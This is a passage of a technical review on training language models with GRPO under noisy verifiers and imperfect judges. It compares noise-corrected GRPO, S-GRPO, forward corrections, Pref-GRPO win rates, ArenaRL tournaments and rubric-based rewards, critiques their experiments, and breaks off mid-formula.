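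The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. "Destructive" fairly describes the largest losses but is a strong word for a loss of 1.5 points.

Zhu and Kang found that naturally occurring errors did similar harm. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original.

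### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that models could improve at mathematics when trained on incorrect labels, rewards for format alone or random rewards. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the gains were particularly large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and smaller for the OLMo2 and Llama 3 models.

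The result for random rewards is puzzling because J is zero. Each response has an expected advantage of zero, so the comparison within the group teaches nothing about which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes three competing explanations:

- **Contamination.** Qwen's training data may have included the benchmark problems, so that almost any further training could bring out memorized solutions.
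- **Clipping.** A 20% upper limit stops a token with a probability of 0.01 at 0.012, but it can never restrain a token at 0.9, because 1.08 is more than certainty. Training can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even if the rewards are random.
- **Evaluation.** The gains may come from the way researchers tested the models. In some experiments, random rewards brought no consistent improvement or made the model worse.

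Plesner and colleagues confirm that clipping prevents random rewards from cancelling exactly. But the leftover term in their derivation only pulls token probabilities back inside the clipping limits, so it is unlikely to produce large gains by itself.

Zhu and Kang's criticism applies mainly to the result for incorrect labels. Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported that training on incorrect labels gave a MATH-500 score within 5 points of training on correct ones. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers mixed into the incorrect set, the gap widened to 9 points, and learning to format answers could explain the remaining improvement.

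They also trained a model on random integers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys, and it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This doesn't refute the gains from random rewards, because training on random keys marks nearly every response wrong and reinforces the occasional lucky guess, whereas random rewards don't depend on the answer. The closest test outside mathematics is Rad and colleagues' coding run at J = 0, which gained 0.6 points. The large gains from random rewards therefore probably depend on something specific to Qwen's math models and the benchmarks, and they are poor evidence that GRPO tolerates useless verifiers.

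In a 2025 study, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang also object to this study, arguing that random flips misrepresent rule-based verifiers, which make the same mistake every time. The result is still good evidence about random flips, but its relevance to real verifiers is limited.

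### Why tolerance differs so much

The type of error also determines the effect of longer training. With independent flips and a positive J, a longer run gives the policy time to catch up, at least in theory. With wrong keys, a longer run can put it further behind. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports that accuracy rises at a similar pace on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems early in training, but later falls behind on the incorrectly labelled ones. A short experiment can therefore exaggerate the harm from random flips and understate the harm from wrong keys.

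Base models also differ in ways that J does not capture. Lv and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that corrupting up to 30% of labels made little difference in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% corruption, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph problems got worse once corruption reached 50%. Llama's training reward on math was nearly the same at every level of corruption, so a log of training rewards would not have revealed the problem. This suggests that the model was learning the incorrect answers.

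The error rate that training can withstand therefore varies between runs. A trainer can measure it for a particular model and budget by randomly flipping some of an existing verifier's verdicts in a short pilot run. Flipping each verdict with probability p multiplies J by 1 − 2p, so a 10% flip rate lowers J by a fifth. If accuracy against trusted labels barely changes, the run has some margin for random error. If accuracy drops sharply, repairing the verifier or correcting for its known error rates is likely to be worthwhile. The pilot cannot reveal errors that the policy learns to trigger, or wrong answer keys, which the trainer has to find by checking a sample of the keys.

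## Correcting rewards when error rates are known

A trainer who has measured a verifier's false-positive rate f and false-negative rate n can adjust the rewards instead of repairing the verifier. The adjustment can restore the update's average strength, but it can't show which responses the verifier misjudged.

### Noise-corrected GRPO, step by step

El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a supervised learning method that corrects for mislabelled training examples. They set aside 20% of the training problems, keep the correct solutions to half of them, and introduce errors into the solutions to the other half by changing numbers or adding bugs. They then estimate f and n from how the reward model classifies the solutions in each half.

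They then replace each recorded reward r with

r̂ = (r − f) / J

If f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, then J = 0.7. An accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The corrected reward matches the true mark on average, since a correct response averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 and an incorrect one averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

In standard GRPO, this replacement has no effect as long as J is positive. It multiplies every reward by 1/J and shifts it by −f/J, and standardization cancels both, just as it does for a uniformly harsh judge. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the denominator. They estimate the variance that the true marks would have, by subtracting the part that comes from the verifier's errors:

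Z = Var(r̂) − [m̂ × n(1 − n) + (1 − m̂) × f(1 − f)] / J²

Here m̂ is the mean of the corrected rewards. The new denominator is √Z.

Suppose the verifier accepts two responses out of eight. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.437 (with the G − 1 formula), and errors account for 0.214 of it. That leaves Z = 0.223 and √Z = 0.472.

| | Two accepted responses | Six rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
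| Recorded reward | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected reward | 1.29 | −0.14 |
| Standardized advantage, from either reward | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Advantage with √Z as the denominator | +2.27 | −0.76 |

The full correction enlarges every advantage in this group by 40%.

The estimate fails in some lopsided groups. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight responses, the variance is 0.255 and the error term is 0.342, so Z is negative. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct responses would reject 1.6 of eight correct ones on average, so a single rejection is no evidence that the responses differ in quality. El Mansouri and colleagues replace a negative Z with a small positive minimum, which makes the advantages very large. With a minimum of 0.0001, the rejected response would get an advantage of −125. They limit the length of each gradient, which limits the damage from one step, but such a group could still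 dominate its batch.

### Without division, a constant multiplier

Most of the experiments use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With m as the mean of the group's recorded rewards, the corrected advantage is then

(r − f)/J − (m − f)/J = (r − m)/J

The false-positive rate cancels, and the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 if J is 0.7. Multiplying the reward part of the objective by 1/J has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by J and then the whole objective by 1/J. So a trainer could get the same result without correcting any rewards, by weakening the KL penalty and taking larger steps.

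The larger steps may not occur, because El Mansouri and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A constant factor on the whole gradient therefore largely cancels. The remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty, with β at 0.007 instead of 0.01.

They report no run with a different KL coefficient β or learning rate, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of ordinary retuning. An easy control would be to leave the rewards uncorrected and multiply β by J. They suggest adapting the regularization to the noise as future work.

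### What the experiments found

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction first with random flips at known rates and then with three existing reward models. They converted the models' continuous scores to 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The table shows some of the Dr. GRPO results. APPS is a set of programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | Source of the rewards | Factor 1/J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
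|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Flips, f = 0.1, n = 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Flips, f = 0.1, n = 0.2 | 1.43 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Flips, f = 0.1, n = 0.2 | 1.43 | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.70 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.70 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.17 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
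| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.17 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 4.22 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 4.22 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The corrected run scored higher in all 16 comparisons with random flips and all six with reward models. That is too consistent to be chance, but it's hard to see why reducing β from 0.01 to 0.007 would raise the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 11 points. That model also did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with error-free ones (65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Since the correction adds no information about which answers are right, another possibility is that their settings were poor for the error-free run.

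For GRPO with division, they ran three comparisons, all with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

| Source of the rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, f = 0.2, n = 0.1 | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues cite the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as confirmation that correcting the rewards alone is not enough. But by their own algebra, the first two columns should not differ, because the advantages are identical. The 3.7-point gap is better read as a measure of how much two equivalent runs can differ. The full correction's gains over no correction, 2.2 to 2.8 points, are smaller than that gap, although it came out ahead all three times.

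The main experiments also ran without ratio clipping. In the 50-step test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, accuracy was 51.3% with neither safeguard, 57.0% with standard PPO clipping, 58.0% with the correction and 61.0% with both. So the correction still helps when clipping is used, but in this setting clipping alone gave most of the gain that the correction alone did. With much tighter clipping, the correction raised accuracy by about one point at the two lower noise levels and lowered it by 1.2 points at the highest. These results would fit the idea that the correction helps by letting the policy move further.

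### What the calibration costs

On GSM8K, setting aside 20% of the data gave 747 correct and 747 spoiled solutions. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the resulting estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value, which is 18% of J for AceMath-7B-RM and 23% for Llama3.1-8B-ORM. By the same formula, getting within 10% of J would take about 2,500 solutions of each kind for the first reward model and 4,100 for the second, which is more than GSM8K's 7,473 training problems could supply. The guarantee is conservative, since the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives 95% intervals of about ±6% and ±10% of J, respectively, for the same samples.

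The error rates hardly need to be precise when Dr. GRPO is used with one global pair of rates, because an error in J only changes the constant factor. Precision matters more when √Z is in the denominator, since a small change in the rates can push Z below zero.

The choice of calibration responses is a bigger weakness. A policy's mistakes don't typically look like a correct solution with one number changed, and Fiedler's biology example showed that a judge's J on one source of answers can be a poor guide to its J on another. Labelling the policy's own responses would be better, but it would add a labelling cost that using GSM8K's reference solutions avoids.

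### S-GRPO shrinks what noise-corrected GRPO enlarges

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar noise model. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward flips with the same probability p in either direction. If a share a of the group has a reward of 1, the estimated true share is

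t = (a − p) / (1 − 2p)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. S-GRPO then multiplies the group's advantages by the weight w that minimizes the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the true one. Both advantages are standardized, so that difference equals w² − 2wc + 1, where c is their correlation. The minimum is at w = c, which gives

w = (1 − 2p) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(a(1 − a))

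Random errors weaken a standardized update by this same fraction. S-GRPO multiplies the update by it, weakening the update a second time, to keep each single update as close as possible to the true one. Noise-corrected GRPO in effect divides by it, which makes the average update correct but increases the random errors. The table compares the two methods for groups of eight with an error rate of 15% in both directions.

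| Accepted out of 8 | S-GRPO multiplies advantages by | Noise-corrected GRPO multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | a large factor set by the minimum for Z |

Lopsided groups are the least trustworthy because the verifier's errors alone could have produced them. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts 15% of wrong responses, it will accept 1.2 of them on average. A single acceptance is therefore no evidence that any response is correct, so S-GRPO skips the group, which is safer than dividing by √Z.

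Skipping these groups loses a lot of useful training signal if the assumed error rate is too high. When a policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and the verifier is accurate, two thirds of the mixed groups contain exactly one success, and S-GRPO with p = 0.15 discards them all. HA-DW, which gives rare successes extra weight, also has reported gains on math benchmarks, so it's unclear from the experiments whether rare successes should get less weight or more when the verifier is accurate.

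Shen and colleagues don't measure the rate p in S-GRPO. They treat it as a setting to tune, and use 0.10 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.15 for two smaller models. The errors that concern them are mostly correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which an answer checker can't detect. They trained the models on 8,500 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over four math benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
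|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The 2.4-point gain over Dr. GRPO on the smallest model is the only one measured under the same conditions. For the other two models, Shen and colleagues took the Dr. GRPO scores from earlier publications, while their own scores average each run's three best checkpoints, which inflates them. Like S-GRPO, Dr. GRPO gives more weight to groups that are more evenly split between successes and failures. With p = 0.10, a group with two successes in eight gets 90% of the weight of an evenly split group under S-GRPO and 87% under Dr. GRPO, so the two methods differ noticeably only for groups split seven to one.

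Shen and colleagues also flipped 20% of the rewards at random. GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning. They call GRPO's result a collapse, but GRPO may only have been learning slowly, since Rad and colleagues saw it improve over 1,410 updates at a lower J than these flips produce.

### Rates that vary by prompt or over time

When error rates differ between prompts, correcting for them changes how much each prompt influences the update relative to the others, which a change to the learning rate cannot do. Suppose J is 0.9 for problems with whole-number answers and 0.5 for those with fractions. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, errors reduce the first kind of problem to 90% of its influence and the second to 50%. Dividing each problem's advantages by its own J restores the balance.

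El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows a separate pair of error rates for each prompt, but their experiments use one pair for all prompts. Xin provides evidence that the rates vary widely. Among 5,556 human-labelled answers, exact string matching gave the right verdict on 60% of answers with units and 94% of those with trailing spaces. Xin suggests choosing the most accurate verifier for each form of answer, which gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of answers it covered. That figure is probably too high, because Xin used the same labels to choose the verifiers and to test them.

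Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, update the false-negative rate during training. Their "backward" correction needs both error rates, like noise-corrected GRPO, but their "forward" correction needs only n. One rate is enough if an accepted response gets a weight of n and a rejected one gets −(1 − n). The expected weights are then

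(1 − n) × n − n × (1 − n) = 0 for a correct response, and fn − (1 − f)(1 − n) = −J for an incorrect one

On average, the update lowers the probability of incorrect responses only, which makes correct ones more likely. However, these weights are the recorded reward minus the constant 1 − n, so subtracting the group mean would remove that constant. Gupta and Joshi note that group normalization would cancel such corrections, so they must be applied afterward.

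To estimate n, a small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejects. If the verifier accepts 60 of 100 answers, and the rechecks suggest that 10 of the 40 rejected answers are correct, then n is about 10/70, or 14%, assuming the accepted answers are correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction scored 31.2 with injected false rejections that depended on format, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

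A second verifier can also overturn individual rejections, which is more direct than using it to estimate an average error rate. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does this, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The setups differ, but on these figures correcting individual verdicts works at least as well as adjusting rewards with an estimated error rate. TinyV's false-positive rate is unknown.

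Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys and gave it the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. On the uncorrected BIRD database questions, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points below for plain GRPO. The correction fails because, on a problem with a wrong key, every correct response still gets a weight of −(1 − n), while an incorrect response that matches the key gets n. The update therefore favours the wrong answer whatever the value of n.

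### When people disagree about the right label

All these corrections assume that every response is truly right or wrong. If people disagree, a trainer can define the majority's verdict as the truth, but then the correction removes the disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers approve of one response and 40% approve of another, and the reward for each comes from a randomly chosen reader. With the majority's verdict as the truth, f and n are both 0.4 and J is 0.2. The corrected rewards average (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1 for the first response and (0.4 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0 for the second. These are the averages that uncorrected rewards would have if every reader approved of the first response and none approved of the second, because this definition of truth makes every minority opinion a verifier error.

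The assumption of independent errors also means something different for readers than for a checker. It requires that a checker's mistakes don't depend on features such as notation, which Xin's results already make doubtful. With readers, the assumption is that disagreement with the majority doesn't depend on what the response says. That is implausible for questions of value, where people who share an outlook tend to object to the same responses. If a whole group's verdicts share an error, Z also subtracts variance that the error never added.

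A checker's error rates can change during training as the policy's answers change, so the trainer has to measure them again. For subjective judgments, the rates also depend on whose labels the trainer compares against. A judge may have a J of 0.6 against one community's labels and 0.1 against another's. A larger calibration sample would only make both estimates more precise, so the trainer has to decide whose labels count before measuring the error rates.

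## Turning subjective judgments into rewards

Designers must choose what form a judgment takes as well as whose labels count. A judge can give an essay a score out of ten, mark it as a pass or a fail, check it against a list of criteria, or compare it with the other essays in the group. These forms produce different advantages even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose eight essays have true qualities of 9.0, 8.6, 8.4, 8.2, 8.0, 7.8, 7.6 and 4.0. The table shows the standardized advantages of four of them.

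| What the judge reports | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | +0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | −2.54 |
| Score rounded to a whole number | +0.85 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −2.54 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 8 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Full ranking | +1.53 | −0.22 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

Using the scores as rewards lets the one very bad essay dominate the update. A pass mark gives the 7.6 essay the same reward as the 4.0. A ranking spaces the essays evenly, so the 7.6 gets 71% of the worst essay's penalty even though it is nearly as good as the 8.0. Ranking makes sense if the judge orders essays well but the gaps between its scores mean little. If the gaps are informative, ranking discards that information.

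A rubric's score is the sum of its criterion scores, so the first two rows apply to it. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six totals, while grading each criterion from 0 to 10 in whole points allows 51.

### Judges that give everything a high score

Judges often use only the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The preferred response to a prompt often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected one only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, with ties counted as failures, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

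A saturated judge, which gives nearly every response the top score, has no influence on most groups but a large influence on the few where its scores differ. If it gives all eight responses in a group a 10, every advantage is zero. Adding its scores to another reward doesn't help, because a constant cancels within the group, so the eight judge calls have no effect on the update. But if one response gets a 9 and the other seven get a 10, standardization gives the lower-scored response an advantage of −2.65.

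The average scores of Sunkavalli's twelve judges on the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, yet their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant offset like this cancels within a group, so leniency is a problem only when it pushes good responses against the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which covers research-level mathematics, found that two GPT-OSS judges used most of a ten-point scale, while the scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B clustered near 10. A trainer could tell which kind of judge they have from a histogram of its scores on the policy's own responses.

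Sometimes two responses get the same score even though the judge's probabilities for them differ. A language model judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual procedure keeps only the most probable one. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. Both get an 8, but their average scores are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that keeping only the most probable score can lose such distinctions and recommends using the whole distribution. This requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it breaks ties even when the small differences between averages don't reflect quality.

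Single scores are also noisy relative to the gaps between responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between competing responses was 0.19 to 0.36 points. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, one score per response ranks such a pair correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. The study attributes 44.7% of the total variance to the judge's randomness and the rest to differences between questions. Subtracting the group mean removes differences between questions, so noise could make up a larger share of the variance within a group.

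The problem gets worse as training succeeds. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rescored responses from a training run for AI agents and found that the judge's noise was about as large as the spread of scores within a group. They attribute this to an improving policy writing increasingly similar responses, which the judge scores within a narrow range such as 0.8 to 0.9.

### True-or-false criteria or scores from 0 to 10

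More grades per criterion should reduce ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO, using eight responses per query. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, graded each criterion as true or false in one condition and from 0 to 10 in the other. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two benchmarks per field.

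With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs had identical rewards, depending on the setting, and in 3% to 8% of groups every response had the same reward. Scores from 0 to 10 lowered the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of fully tied groups in seven. They also gave a higher mean result than the verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Ten out of sixteen is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least that often 23% of the time. The comparisons also come in pairs that share the same trained policies, and many differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Scores did better in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the eight with the smaller judge. One of the larger gains was on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, where Qwen3-1.7B trained with GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.557 to 0.589,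 with standard deviations of about 0.01.

Scores were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts when Zhang, Li and colleagues compared both with the consensus of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with scores in all four settings, although training on its scores usually produced better policies. The two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because a score one point from the consensus gets 90% credit, while a wrong verdict gets none. This partial credit may also explain part of the greater stability the researchers report for scores.

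Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that fewer ties explain the better policies, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. When they asked the smaller judge to give its verdict before its explanation instead of after, the tie rate rose in all four settings, for example from 36.3% to 43.7%, yet all eight test results improved. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. A judge that declares more ties can evidently train a better policy if the distinctions it does make are sounder.

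Asking the judge to mark the whole rubric in one call saves money but can cause saturation. On the scientific questions, it raised the smaller judge's tie rate from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. It also made this judge more likely to mark criteria as true, especially those early in the list. GPT-OSS-20B's results changed much less.

Finer rewards don't help if the added detail is irrelevant to the task. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model turned into programs. Adding a graded score for reasoning quality to the unit-test reward lowered the average result from 52.3% to 51.6%. Weighting that score by how much the reasoning helped the second model succeed raised the average to 54.9%.

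*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) turned yes-or-no verdicts into continuous rewards to preserve partial credit. Accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 36.2% for the original model to 50.2% after training, but this gain reflects the whole training pipeline, not just the continuous rewards.

### Pref-GRPO and its control

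A judge that can't place responses on a scale may still be able to pick the better of two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. They first trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on scores from two reward models, with eight images per prompt. The scores kept rising while the images got worse. With one reward model, colours became oversaturated from about step 160, and with the other, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

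They blame the division by the group's standard deviation for magnifying tiny differences between near-equal scores, an effect they call "illusory advantage". Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for image i is

wᵢ = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then standardizes the win rates as usual.

Pref-GRPO changes both the form of the reward and the model that provides it. To separate the two effects, Wang, Li and colleagues ran a control that converted the scores of the original reward model, UnifiedReward, into win rates, counting an image as beating another if its score was higher.

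| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores converted into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Only the conversion changes between the second row and the third. It accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gained over score-based rewards on UniGenBench, the researchers' own benchmark, and 0.85 of the 3.25 points on GenEval. The rest came from replacing the reward model with UnifiedReward-Think, which takes both images as input at once. Because that step changes both the model and how it receives the images, the control doesn't show how much each change contributed.

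Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the conversion is the key stabilizing factor, because it also made the drift towards dark images much weaker. That evidence is visual and deserves some weight. But the conversion can't work by preventing small differences from being magnified, because ranking magnifies them before the division takes place. If eight scores differ only in the third decimal place, their win rates still run from 0 to 1.

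A more plausible explanation is that ranking limits the effect of extreme scores. In a group of eight without ties, the largest possible advantage is 1.53 instead of 2.65, and an image that beats the others gains nothing from a higher score. Ranking also removes any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, such as compression at the top of the scale, which standardization does not correct. But ranking does not reduce a bias that decides close comparisons. If UnifiedReward scores the darker of two equally good images slightly higher, the darker image ranks higher.

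### Eight equal responses and a forced choice

Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the judge must pick a winner in each pairwise comparison, so it chooses at random. Each response wins each of its seven comparisons with probability one half, so its win rate has a variance of 0.25/7 = 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. Standardization scales this standard deviation up to one, which gives the group as much influence on training as one in which the judge ordered all eight responses correctly.

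A consistent ranking of eight responses has a standard deviation of 0.33, so before the division the random group is recognizably different. For G responses, the ratio of the two variances is

3 / (G + 1)

which is 1/3 for eight responses and 0.18 for sixteen. Without the division, the random group's typical advantage would be 58% of the consistent group's. Win rates are thus another case where dividing by the group's standard deviation discards useful information.

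The standard deviation of the win rates also measures *cycles*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When every comparison has a winner, a group of eight with a consistent ranking has no cycles, while a random judge produces 14 on average among the 56 possible trios. More cycles always mean a smaller standard deviation. If a group of three forms a cycle, each response wins one of its two comparisons, so the win rates tie and the group drops out of the update. Dropping the group is reasonable if the cycle comes from noise, but the cycle may also arise because one response is the most accurate, another the clearest and the third the shortest, and the judge favors a different quality in each comparison.

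*Permitted ties* are the most direct remedy for forced choices, because a judge that calls every comparison a draw gives all eight responses the same reward. When only some responses tie, the advantages depend on how draws are scored. Suppose one response is best, one is worst and the other six are equal. If a draw counts as half a win, the advantages are +2.0 for the best, 0 for the middle six and −2.0 for the worst. If a draw counts as no win for either side, as in ArenaRL's full round of comparisons, they are +2.6, −0.3 and −0.8, so the middle six fall below average and the worst gets less than half the penalty.

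*Order bias* is a judge's tendency to favour the response it sees first or second. If a judge always picks the first, and the program always shows the lower-numbered response first, eight equal responses get a perfectly consistent ranking by number. The standard deviation is then 0.33, so the bias can't be detected from it. ArenaRL has the judge compare each pair in both orders and adds up the scores, which cancels a constant preference for one position. Random choices cancel only partly. If the trainer records a draw whenever the two orders disagree, a judge that picks at random still picks a winner in half of the pairs. The standard deviation falls from 0.19 to 0.13, and standardization again scales it up to one.

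Win rates are more robust to occasional errors when there are real differences between the items compared. If each comparison is wrong with probability p, the expected win rate's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2p. When Wang, Li and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the comparisons during training, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 obtained with scores instead of win rates. The reversals were independent, so this result is weak evidence of how win rates would perform with a judge that consistently favors dark images.

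### Ranking a group with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 calls to the judge, which is 28 for eight responses, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for 64. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. In a timing test by Wang, Li and colleagues, switching from scores to comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. Their judge ran many comparisons in parallel on four dedicated GPUs, so the increase would be larger with a slower judge or less hardware.

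ArenaRL reduces the number of comparisons with a tournament:

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable token. This response serves as an anchor.
2. The judge compares every other response with the anchor, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The responses enter a knockout bracket in which the highest seed meets the lowest, so that the strongest don't eliminate one another early.
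4. The round a response reaches determines its final rank, and average scores from its earlier matches separate those that went out in the same round.

The anchor comparisons and the bracket each take G − 1 matches, so the total is 14 with eight responses and 30 with sixteen. Comparing responses only with the anchor would halve the number of matches, but it distinguishes poorly between two responses that both beat the anchor or both lose to it.

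Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the seeded bracket estimates advantages almost as accurately as a full round, and that agents trained this way beat GRPO-trained ones at travel planning, online research and writing. They measure accuracy against the full round, so the first result shows that the estimates agree with the judge, not that they agree with people.

The judge's mistakes also do more harm in a bracket than in a full round-robin. If the judge picks the better response 80% of the time, the best of eight responses has a 51% chance of winning all three of its matches and a 20% chance of losing in the first round. In a round-robin, it would lose more than half of its seven comparisons only 3% of the time.

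Another option is to show the judge the whole group at once. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, and then score and rank all the responses in a single call. Training penalizes the model more for swapping responses that deserve a 5 and a 2 than for swapping responses that deserve a 2 and a 1. The scores preserve information about the gaps between responses that a ranking alone loses. But a single misreading can affect every response in the group, and the trainer has no separate comparisons to check for cycles.

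Rankings can also give too much weight to common responses. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that several copies of a mediocre solution can together outweigh a single excellent one. Suppose one program is best, four are near-identical runners-up and three tie for last. If a draw counts as half a win, the best program gets an advantage of +1.67, and the four runners-up get +0.48 each, or +1.91 in total. The paper's method, RiVER, ranks programs separately on each test case and gives the winner extra weight.

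RiVER improved two models on both the optimization contests they trained for and ordinary coding problems, whereas training on raw scores improved them only on the contests. RiVER scores programs by running them, so the top-scoring program really is the best on that test case. With a noisy judge, the top scorer among eight similar responses is often just the one whose score the noise raised most, and giving it extra weight would amplify that error.

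### Rubrics that work like exams

A points total treats any two responses that satisfy the same number of equally weighted criteria as equal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat a rubric as an exam. Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, gives each criterion j a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ. The second number describes how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z satisfies the criterion with probability

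Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

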